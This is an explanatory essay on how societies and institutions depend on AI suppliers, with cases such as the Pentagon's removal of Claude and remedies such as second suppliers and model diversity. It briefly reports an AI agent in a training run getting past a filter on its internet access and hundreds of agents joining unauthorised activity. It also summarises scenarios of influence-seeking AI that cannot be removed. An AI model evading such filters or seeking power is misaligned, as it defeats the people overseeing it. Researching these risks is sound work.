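Cursor's users could have coped fairly easily. They would have kept Claude, Gemini and Grok in the same editor, as tbreak pointed out, and could have connected their own paid accounts if they wanted OpenAI's models. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for 5 per cent of the tool's AI traffic, according to Hart (2026), in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12*. Truell had good reason to play down the loss, and even a small share of traffic could matter a great deal to the programmers who produced it.

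The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cut-off date. On 2 December it announced an agreement to keep supplying the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and to include Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, but the companies disclosed no financial terms. Clubic repeats unconfirmed speculation about OpenAI's motives, including that it wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. If that is right, OpenAI needed this customer, and a single programmer or a small clinic could not count on being needed in the same way.

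OpenAI made its other decision in September 2026, after an AI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access. OpenAI announced that it would pause training and also "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models". Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser.

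Read literally, this could have stopped agents that customers were paying for, but the Associated Press reported it as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models. If it applied only to models inside the company, customers at most had to wait longer for future products. The pause is therefore poor evidence about dependence, although a supplier would find such a pause much harder to order if many customers could not work without its agents.

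### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US Department of Defense, not Anthropic, ordered the removal of Anthropic's service during their dispute, because the department feared what the company might prevent it from doing.

Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. The department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department's chief information officer then ordered them removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

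Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings until shortly before this. A Pentagon official recalled warning Hegseth about it, and described a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised that the department might be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work.

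Estimates of how long a replacement would take varied widely, partly because people were estimating different tasks. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which sells data software to the military, said it was "simple to swap out the models". But Palantir's Maven system, which supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, had instructions and workflows built with Claude. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

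Users inside the department thought that replacing Claude everywhere could take up to 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*. They would have to rebuild connections to other software and recheck every system that relied on the model. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that recertifying substitutes for classified networks would take 12 to 18 months, according to Parameter. Parameter also reports that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

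Some of these people wanted to keep Claude, which gave them a reason to give long estimates. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes users who delayed removing it and others who planned to return to it once the dispute ended. But the department's leaders also doubted that every unit could stop using it in time. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* reports that a memo of 6 March allowed exemptions for critical operations where "no viable alternative exists".

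Two courts then disagreed about the ban, applying different laws. In August a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation made under a law about sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that the law did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's determination by two votes to one. The law it applied covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet that test. Most AI developers train their models to refuse something, so the same reasoning might apply to other suppliers. Anthropic later asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

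About eight months after the designation, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). That was sooner than the 12 to 18 months people had predicted, but an organisation can stop using a tool without replacing it. The department's statement does not show that the staff with the spreadsheets have a replacement, or that any replacements work as well as Anthropic's products did.

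### Who could move

The length of notice matters as much as the difficulty of switching. If switching takes longer than the notice period, the customer is without an adequate service for the difference. If the Pentagon had needed 12 to 18 months to switch, as Saunders estimated, the 180 days' notice would have left it with a gap of roughly six to twelve months.

| Who lost or stood to lose the service | Notice | Substitute | Time to move |
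|---|---|---|---|
| Users of Fable 5 | None | Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model | Almost none for conversations, longer for software built on Fable 5 |
| Khan | Not reported | Proton Mail | Probably short for email alone |
| Cursor's users | 76 days | Other models in the same editor | Minutes, plus some adjustment |
| Defense Department | 180 days | Other companies' models and some manual work | About eight months to stop using Claude |

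The Pentagon is the clearest example of dependence, even though it is by far the richest customer in the table and could choose from several competing models. It was slow to switch because it had authorised only one model for secret work and had built other systems around it. A programmer using Cursor could pick another model from a menu without anyone's permission. Hospitals and banks probably fall between the two, since they also have to test and approve software before they rely on it.

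The evidence is weakest on financial costs. The contract's $200 million value is the most that Anthropic could have earned from it, and doesn't measure what the department spent on replacing Claude. The Fable 5 and Cursor cases suggest that switching costs are low for individual users, but a company that had to retest its products would have paid more, and those costs seldom become public.

In all four cases, other suppliers continued to operate. A British firm that kept ChatGPT as its fallback for Claude would have been well prepared for June 2026, but it would have lost both at once if the order had covered every advanced American model. Even if the two companies have separate data centres, engineers and owners, both are subject to American law, and adding a second American supplier cannot remove that common cause of failure.

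## Whether dependence could lead to catastrophe

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a great famine or war, or damage that people could never undo. The worst kind, an *existential catastrophe*, is human extinction or the permanent loss of people's power to shape their own future. If the United States cut foreign users off from every advanced American AI model, millions of organisations would need a substitute, but most would probably find one or manage without, so the harm would probably fall far short of a catastrophe.

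For the loss of a system to do that much harm, five things would have to be true together:

- People need what the system provides in order to survive or keep order, as they need food, water and electricity.
- The failure covers a whole country or more, so little help can come from outside.
- It lasts longer than people's stocks and savings.
- No fallback can do enough of the work.
- A single trigger strikes everywhere at about the same time.

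No failure described so far met all five conditions. The CrowdStrike update crashed machines worldwide at once, but staff had repaired nearly all of them within ten days. The attack on Change Healthcare caused trouble for months, but only in one country, and loans helped clinics stay open.

Suppose one program plans nearly all of a country's food deliveries, and homes and shops hold five days' food. The time people go short is then:

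Shortage = the shorter of repair time and substitution time − stocks

If supplies last five days and engineers need 20 days to repair the program, but staff can organise deliveries by phone after eight, people go short for 8 − 5 = 3 days. If nobody remembers how to plan deliveries and a makeshift system would take 30 days to set up, people go short until the program is repaired, which is 20 − 5 = 15 days. The fault is the same in both cases, but the longer shortage could kill many people.

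The five conditions are not independent. A cheap, reliable product that everybody buys can create wide reach, remove the fallbacks and expose all its users to the same trigger. Suppose each condition held for one service in ten. If all five were independent, they would coincide in one service in 100,000. If wide reach, missing fallbacks and a shared trigger always came together, and the other two conditions remained independent, all five would coincide in one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides can disagree so widely about the risk.

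An automated system that takes a wrong action can do irreversible harm much faster than one that stops working. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical "flash war" in which one country's automated defences react to a false alarm and another's retaliate before anyone can intervene. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. Without a person to make that judgement, an automated system could cause a catastrophe within minutes.

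### Failing together in a crisis

The two main *International AI Safety Reports* warn of failures that strike many sectors at once. The 2025 report gives the example of a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies to attack at the same time. The 2026 report adds that models from different developers may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. It also notes that a model used in so many sectors is very hard to test fully before release. Neither report estimates how likely such a catastrophe is.

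In *What failure looks like* (2019), the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how a shared failure could become permanent. He assumes that developers have not learned how to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want. A system that sought influence for its own ends would do well in training, because good results would lead people to rely on it. He considers it very plausible that training would produce such systems, but does not know how often.

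As long as people could still replace these systems, the systems would benefit from being useful and seeming harmless. Some would occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. If people handled the small failures well, they might never have a medium-sized one to warn them. They would keep automating until they could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

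Christiano expects the final failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts some systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they start to fail. Their failures worsen the disturbance, which disrupts more systems, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. In his scenario, people can't clear up and rebuild as they would after an ordinary accident, because the remaining systems seek influence and are too capable to remove.

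The cascade in this story doesn't require AI with aims of its own. *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2020 that the pandemic had disrupted many companies' models, which were trained on ordinary shopping behaviour. At one Indian sauce supplier, bulk orders broke the automated stock system. A single event had disrupted unrelated models at the same time, although people were there to correct them.

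Christiano's claim that the damage would be permanent depends on AI systems pursuing influence together. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined the same unauthorised activity. This is evidence that copies of a system can misbehave together as well as stop together, but much weaker evidence that they could hold on to power against everyone's wishes.

### Harm that nobody intends

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible. One of its six types covers harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. Its real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, which Critch and Russell blame on the combined effect of many firms' trading programs. They write that people were able to reverse the damage, though an automatic pause in trading came first.

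Critch and Russell also tell a story in which competing companies buy software to help their managers and then let it do nearly all the managing. Firms that keep human managers are slower and more expensive, so they close. The automated firms prefer to trade with one another because they all respond quickly. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, transport and manufacturing forms a "production web" that can supply everything it needs.

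For some years most people are better off, because goods are cheap. But the firms pursue goals such as profit and market share, which their software learned by copying business leaders, and auditors cannot follow what the firms do. The firms begin to use up farmland and drinking water. By the time people agree that the firms are dangerous, they rely on them for basic needs. Even an orderly shutdown would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

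The story requires machines that can do almost any job and governments that fail to act for years. Critch and Russell cite the oil industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate, as evidence that governments can be slow. The history of leaded petrol partly supports them. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Governments eventually got rid of it, but they had unleaded petrol to replace it with.

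### Institutions that no longer need people

People depend on companies and governments, which need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why institutions serve people at all. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American output as pay, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Even a dictator has a reason to educate people if he needs skilled workers and a willing army.

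If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and would have less reason to keep its citizens content. A strike would achieve little if the employer could use machines instead. Companies could also spend their profits on influencing voters and lawmakers, who might otherwise have protected human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be rich but have little say. Later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

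Countries that live on oil offer a partial test, because their governments also need less from taxpayers, though they still need people to run the state. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government that needs less from taxpayers therefore doesn't always turn against its people.

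In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the forces that make the problem worse. He argues that people who lose their work and influence would probably organise against the change, and cites the textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently.

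Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think competition would overcome it, since a country that kept people in charge might become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Jedlička's examples give his objection mixed support, because he grants that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects. His objection is strongest against the claim that the decline would be global and permanent, which would require resistance to fail in every important country and keep failing.

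Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe a related danger, enfeeblement, in which people lose the ability to run their own society. Companies replace workers with AI to stay competitive, and AI makes the world faster and more complicated, so people need more AI to deal with it. Eventually they have little reason to learn difficult skills and no longer understand how the things they rely on work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that each decision to use AI may be sensible but make independent work slightly harder, until going back is practically impossible.

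The evidence on lost skills supports only a small part of the argument that enfeeblement could lead to catastrophe. The AI trials lasted minutes or months, and the studies of doctors have conflicting results. A society also doesn't need everyone to keep a skill. A few thousand engineers who could run the power grid by hand might be enough, if someone paid them to stay in practice. For enfeeblement to lead to catastrophe, specialists would therefore have to lose their skills as well as the public, without anyone noticing in time.

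### The cost of switching off

A society may keep running a system even after discovering that it is dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that once AI is part of power grids or the internet, many people may refuse to accept the disruption of turning it off. The 2026 safety report makes the more modest point that developers find problems hard to fix after release because repairs interrupt their customers' work.

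Suppose an electricity company learns that its control software has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster costing £50 billion. Replacing the software takes a year, so leaving it on until then has an expected cost of 0.01 × £50 billion = £500 million. If engineers can run the grid by hand for an extra £100 million, the company should switch the software off. If they can't, and switching off would cause blackouts costing £5 billion, leaving it on looks cheaper, even though the software is just as dangerous. If the replacement took ten years, the chance of a disaster in that time would be nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

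The company would be even less willing to switch the system off if most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano argued that the problem could eventually go beyond cost, because people would have no other way to get things done and AI systems more powerful than humans could stop anyone who tried to undo this dependence.

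Governments have sometimes shut down systems that very many people relied on. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was off. Japan burned more imported fuel, used less electricity and avoided a general collapse. But *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that higher electricity prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

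Japan had other power stations, and an accident had made the danger obvious. It would be harder to stop using an AI system that had replaced its alternatives and had shown a small chance of disaster in tests. The Post Office's continued use of Horizon and the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude suggest that organisations often keep a system they have condemned when it is difficult to replace.

### Accidents in tightly linked systems

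In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so operators thought it had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling because of a misleading reading on another instrument, and part of the reactor's core melted.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow generalised from this accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with no slack to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely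 spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, though they may be rare. He warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. The AWS failure of October 2025 fits this description. AWS ran extra copies of a program for safety, and the failure began when the copies interfered with each other.

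Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both of Perrow's properties but had few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, spare staff and a habit of letting junior people stop an operation. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of American nuclear forces. He sided mainly with Perrow after finding many near-accidents, although none had led to an accidental war.

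The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's two properties were hard to measure and that few accidents fitted the theory. Even Three Mile Island might have been preventable, because a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977 and nobody adequately warned operators elsewhere. If Hopkins is right, ordinary good management can prevent more accidents than Perrow thought.

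Perrow's theory is a good reason to doubt that anyone can make a large network of AI systems free of accidents. It gives less reason to expect a catastrophe, because an inevitable accident can do limited harm. For example, no study has clearly linked any deaths to the radiation from the Three Mile Island accident. Designers can also loosen the coupling, as the futures exchange did with the automatic pause that helped end the flash crash.

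### What insurers expect

Insurers estimate the cost of very large failures because one event could bring claims from thousands of customers. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published two relevant scenarios, one prepared in 2018 with AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling firm, and one in 2023 with the University of Cambridge.

| Scenario | Estimated economic loss | Compared with output |
|---|---|---|
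| One of the three largest clouds is down in the United States for three to six days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | Less than 0.1% of a year's American output |
| Cyberattack on a major payments system, average of three versions | $3.5 trillion over five years | About 0.7% of world output over five years |
| The same attack, most severe version | $16 trillion over five years | About 3% of world output over five years |

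The last two percentages assume that world output stays at its 2023 level of about $105 trillion a year. The most severe version would be an economic disaster, with losses averaging 3 per cent of world output a year for five years. By comparison, world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and then recovered.

These scenarios are evidence that a large outage wouldn't necessarily bring down society. But they can't rule out something worse, because they rest on assumptions about how long each failure would last and how the economy would respond. Money is also a poor measure of how much essential services matter. Farming accounts for only about 4 per cent of world output, yet losing all of it would starve nearly everyone.

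### Whether people would adapt in time

People often adapt to a loss better than forecasts suggest. In 2021 Germany got about 55 per cent of its imported gas from Russia, and some business leaders predicted economic collapse if the supply ended. It ended in 2022. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that Germans cut their gas use by about a fifth, found other suppliers and avoided the predicted collapse.

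Norwegian gas burns in the same boilers as Russian gas, whereas a new AI model may need months of testing, as the Pentagon found. Germany also had several months' warning. But software has an advantage over gas, because engineers can install a working copy on thousands of machines almost at once.

Suppliers have good reasons to prevent and repair faults. After its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike said it would release detection updates in stages. The driverless car company Cruise lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and its owner later closed the robotaxi business, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, continued to grow.

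The 2026 safety report explains why these incentives may be weaker elsewhere. A company has less reason to pay for safety if the harm is delayed, spread among many people or hard to trace, like the harm from a faulty credit score. A supplier also has little reason to pay for protection against disasters so large that they would bankrupt it anyway.

Every major cloud failure so far has been short, but this is weak evidence that a long one is unlikely, because Amazon opened its main cloud services only in 2006. If the chance of a month-long worldwide failure had been the same every year since, 20 years without one would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an annual chance above about 14 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Engineers have other reasons to think the true chance is far lower, such as the separation between data centres in different regions.

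The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will take over essential work quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and expect it to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects the largest effects to take decades and writes that "we have work to do but we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks.

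In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because such policies depend on a single chokepoint. They would rather spread defences throughout society. This puts them closer to Christiano than their forecast suggests, since he also thinks society would need a large effort to reduce its dependence on fragile machines. They disagree with him mainly about whether AI systems will seek power and how much time people have.

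*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI is spreading slowly in safety-critical work but argues that they understate how much it could change. The British financial surveys partly support both sides, since most firms that responded use AI but very few have agents with broad autonomy.

Slow adoption would give regulators more time to find faults and require fallbacks, but more of the people who remember the old methods would retire in the meantime. When SÅRK interviewed Swedish organisations in the late 1970s, they had been adopting computers for about two decades, and most already had no manual routine to return to.

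## Ways to reduce the dependence and what they cost

An organisation can reduce its dependence before a failure, but each remedy protects against only some kinds of failure. For example, a bank that has prepared well for an outage may have done nothing about a faulty credit score.

| Remedy | Helps against | Does not help against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | One supplier's outage or withdrawal | A fault in something both suppliers use | Paying for and testing two services |
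| Deliberately different systems | One flaw disabling every machine | Attackers who need only one way in | More expertise, more software to secure |
| Staged updates | Updates that fail visibly | Silent or delayed faults | Slower repair of known weaknesses |
| Several models combined | Mistakes that only some models make | Mistakes they share | Fees for each model, time for checking |
| Randomised close decisions | The same borderline people losing everywhere | Outages and large errors | Some less accurate choices |
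| Manual work kept in practice | Outages and withdrawals | Work that nobody can do by hand | Staff time |

### A second supplier

In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper kept duplicates in two places, but both belonged to the same Google subscription and were deleted together. In a joint statement, the heads of UniSuper and Google Cloud said that backups with another company had kept the loss of data small. Members could log in again after about a week. Google later said that backups in a separate part of its own cloud had also survived and helped, so backups did not have to be with another company to be useful, as long as the deletion could not reach them.

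A second supplier may not help if it relies on the same component as the first. To find such components, a bank can list everything that each route to a decision needs, ask each supplier what it needs, and continue down to the data centres. It then crosses out one component at a time and checks whether any route still works. If none works without the staff login service, for example, that service is a single point of failure, even if the bank has two AI models on two clouds.

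Mapping matters because a second supplier's value depends on β, the share of failures with a common cause. Suppose a bank's system is down for about nine hours a year at a cost of £50,000 an hour, or roughly £440,000 a year. If a tenth of failures affect both suppliers, an instant switch to the second saves about £390,000 a year. If half do, it saves about £220,000. A second contract costing £300,000 is therefore worth buying only in the first case.

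A map of a bank's dependencies can be wrong because suppliers may keep their own suppliers secret or not know them all. The bank can check the map by disconnecting its main supplier for an afternoon. This test would also show how long it takes to switch to the backup supplier, but it would not reveal errors that both suppliers' models make.

### The dispute over software diversity

Using two suppliers is one way to avoid relying on identical software. Computer security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether organisations should deliberately use different systems.

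Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, criticised the dominance of Microsoft's Windows, which made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They distinguished redundancy from diversity, because a spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but an attack that disables the main computer can also disable a spare with the same flaw. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government, and that Microsoft should publish the details competitors needed to make compatible products. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's market power published the paper, although the seven authors said the views were their own.

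An essay on the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explains why malicious programs affect popular software more. Attackers prefer common targets, and a program that spreads by itself is more likely to find another vulnerable machine when many machines run the same software.

But halving the number of vulnerable machines may not stop the spread. Suppose each infected computer reaches 20 others at random before somebody cleans it. It infects all 20 if they all run the vulnerable system, and ten if half do. The infection dies out only if fewer than one computer in 20 is vulnerable. The 50 per cent cap would have kept half the computers working, which could be very valuable, but it would not have protected the half with the flaw.

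The network engineer Scott Bradner (2004) agreed that using ten unrelated operating systems would limit the damage from one flaw to about a tenth of an organisation's machines, but he thought a buyer would struggle to find more than three. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors of the 2003 paper, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he argued that one system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people with less expertise, and that two kinds of system are little better than one.

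Most businesses kept Windows. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, written about three years after the 2003 paper, reports that they expected diversity to cost more than it would save.

**What diversity protects against.** The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to give nearly all its desktop computers the same software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop to advise it. Their report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, divides attacks into three kinds:

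- *Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. Identical machines help, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and use it everywhere.
- *Technology attacks* exploit errors in the software itself. Identical machines make these worse, because one error exposes all of them.
- *Trust attacks* use one captured machine to reach others that trust it. Different machines can make these worse, because the attacker can start with whichever is weakest.

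Suppose each kind of system has a 20 per cent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, independently of the others:

| Chance that the attacker can capture | One kind of system | Five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one machine | 20% | 67% |
| Every machine, if each needs its own flaw | 20% | 0.03% |
| Every machine, if one gives access to the rest | 20% | 67% |

Mixing different systems almost eliminates the risk of losing everything if the machines are well separated, but more than triples that risk if they are set up to trust one another. An organisation that mixes its systems therefore also has to limit what each machine can do to the others.

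Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops but to add "artificial diversity". Windows Vista, then new, could rearrange part of its memory at random on each machine, so an attack that relied on finding something in a particular place would usually fail. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) repeats their argument and concludes that a monoculture combined with automatic diversity is a sensible defence.

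The workshop's advice depended on configuration attacks being the most common kind, which participants believed but had no data to confirm. The advice is also less useful to a hospital that mainly fears an outage, because when random rearrangement defeats an attack, the program usually crashes, which keeps the data safe but stops the service.

Real failures partly support both sides. The faulty CrowdStrike file of July 2024 crashed only Windows machines, so organisations that also used Apple or Linux computers kept those running. But CrowdStrike's Falcon software had crashed some Linux machines earlier that year. An organisation with both Windows and Linux could have had two smaller failures instead of one large one, which is better if harm grows faster than the number of machines that are down. Neither case involved an attacker choosing the weakest machine, so the objection about trust did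 not apply.

### Releasing updates in stages

A supplier can send an update to a small share of customers first and check for problems before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed before continuing.

Releasing an update in stages helps only if the fault appears during the wait between stages. The flaw behind the CrowdStrike crash was not triggered until five months after it was introduced, so waiting a few days would not have revealed it. A credit-scoring update that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants might pass through every stage unnoticed.

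The wait also delays repairs. Geer and his co-authors noted that the Slammer worm spread in 2003 through a weakness that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, because many users had not installed the fix. Microsoft had issued 39 security fixes by mid-September that year, and some customers tested each one before installing it because a fix could cause new faults. A supplier can shorten the stages to a few hours for an urgent fix.

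Successes are hard to count, because an update that fails on a few machines and goes no further seldom makes the news.

### Models that make different mistakes

In theory, combining many independent scores can produce better decisions than any one of them, but AI models share too many mistakes for a simple vote to do this reliably. A bank can make better use of a second model by having a person check the cases where the two models disagree.

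In the earlier example, the two models are each right on 80 of 100 questions and disagree on 24. If staff answer those 24 correctly, they catch 14 of the main model's 20 mistakes and miss the six on which both models gave the same wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent, staff would miss only one or two. The bank pays for two models and still needs people to decide roughly a quarter of the cases.

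Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether developers could train models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same person. Five models trained on separate data, each with a 10 per cent chance of misjudging an applicant, would all misjudge her with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Cohen and colleagues wanted to get close to that figure with a single dataset.

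Their main result concerns training methods that make some random choices. Let q be the chance that one model misjudges a person. Let ρ be the chance that the method would give her a different answer if it made the same random choices but used another sample of data. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, training k models with fresh random choices gives:

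P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. A method whose answers barely depend on the data produces varied models because its mistakes must come mostly from its random choices, which are made afresh for each model.

However, the guarantee holds for only nine datasets in ten in this example, and all five models might fail together on the rest. The data required also grow roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, which could mean thousands of times the usual amount when ρ = 0.01. Giving each of the five models a separate dataset requires only five times the usual amount. Cohen and colleagues accept that dividing a larger dataset among the models is more practical unless a developer needs a small ρ for another reason.

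They also prove that no training method can fully make up for missing data. If one sound borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on that sample may then refuse its members. With 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 per cent.

A shared foundation model causes a similar problem. Suppose half of the available foundation models give a lender a 20 per cent chance of misjudging an applicant, and the other half give no chance of it. If five lenders each pick a model at random, the chance that all five misjudge the applicant is 0.001 per cent. If they all build on the same randomly chosen model, the chance is 0.016 per cent, sixteen times higher.

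The paper contains no experiments. It covers only yes-or-no decisions and assumes that each case has a fixed right answer. It also counts a failure only when every model is wrong, so it leaves out the harm when one lender in five approves a borrower who cannot repay. If lenders divide a fixed amount of data, each lender's model is trained on fewer examples and may be less accurate.

**Randomising close decisions.** Lenders that share a score can also draw lots near the cut-off, so that they don't all refuse the same people. Suppose ten lenders approve everyone who scores 600 or more, though the score is often wrong by 20 points. All ten refuse an applicant who scores 595. If each lender instead approves applicants at random, with a chance that rises steadily from 0 per cent at 580 to 100 per cent at 620, she has a 37.5 per cent chance at each. The chance that all ten refuse her is then 0.625¹⁰,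 or about 0.9 per cent.

But an applicant with a score of 585 who tries all ten lenders now has a 74 per cent chance of a loan. The lenders have in effect lowered their standard for anyone willing to apply repeatedly, and would have to move the range upwards to compensate. Randomising also doesn't help a sound borrower wrongly scored at 400.

Repeated applications matter less when places are limited. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial of awarding small research grants by lottery among applications that its assessors had judged good enough. Such a lottery loses little accuracy if the assessors could not reliably tell which of those applications were better.

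### Keeping people in practice

Manual work can keep a large organisation running through a serious failure. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, a Danish shipping company. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that volumes fell by only 20 per cent during the ten days it took to rebuild the systems, because staff handled the rest by hand. This is the company's own account. The attack still cost Maersk an estimated $250 million to $300 million. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana before the attack, because that office held the only surviving copy of the records that control access to its network.

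Staff can keep these skills by regularly working without the system. Doing so one day a month takes nearly 5 per cent of their time. If they decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, the practice can also uncover errors that cause no outage. If the software misjudges 5 per cent of cases, a sample of 100 a month has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If it misjudges one case in 10,000, as in the imaginary chain of shops, the chance is only 1 per cent. Investigating complaints is a better way to find such rare errors.

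### What financial regulators can require

A bank can map its own suppliers, but it cannot see how many of its competitors rely on them. Sweden's SÅRK committee complained in 1979 that nobody added up such risks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to give regulators a register of their contracts for computer services. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, the act covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto-asset companies, among others.

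Three EU authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, the functions it supported and how easily customers could replace it. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that they named 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025, including cloud, data-centre and network companies. The list included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models through their clouds, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

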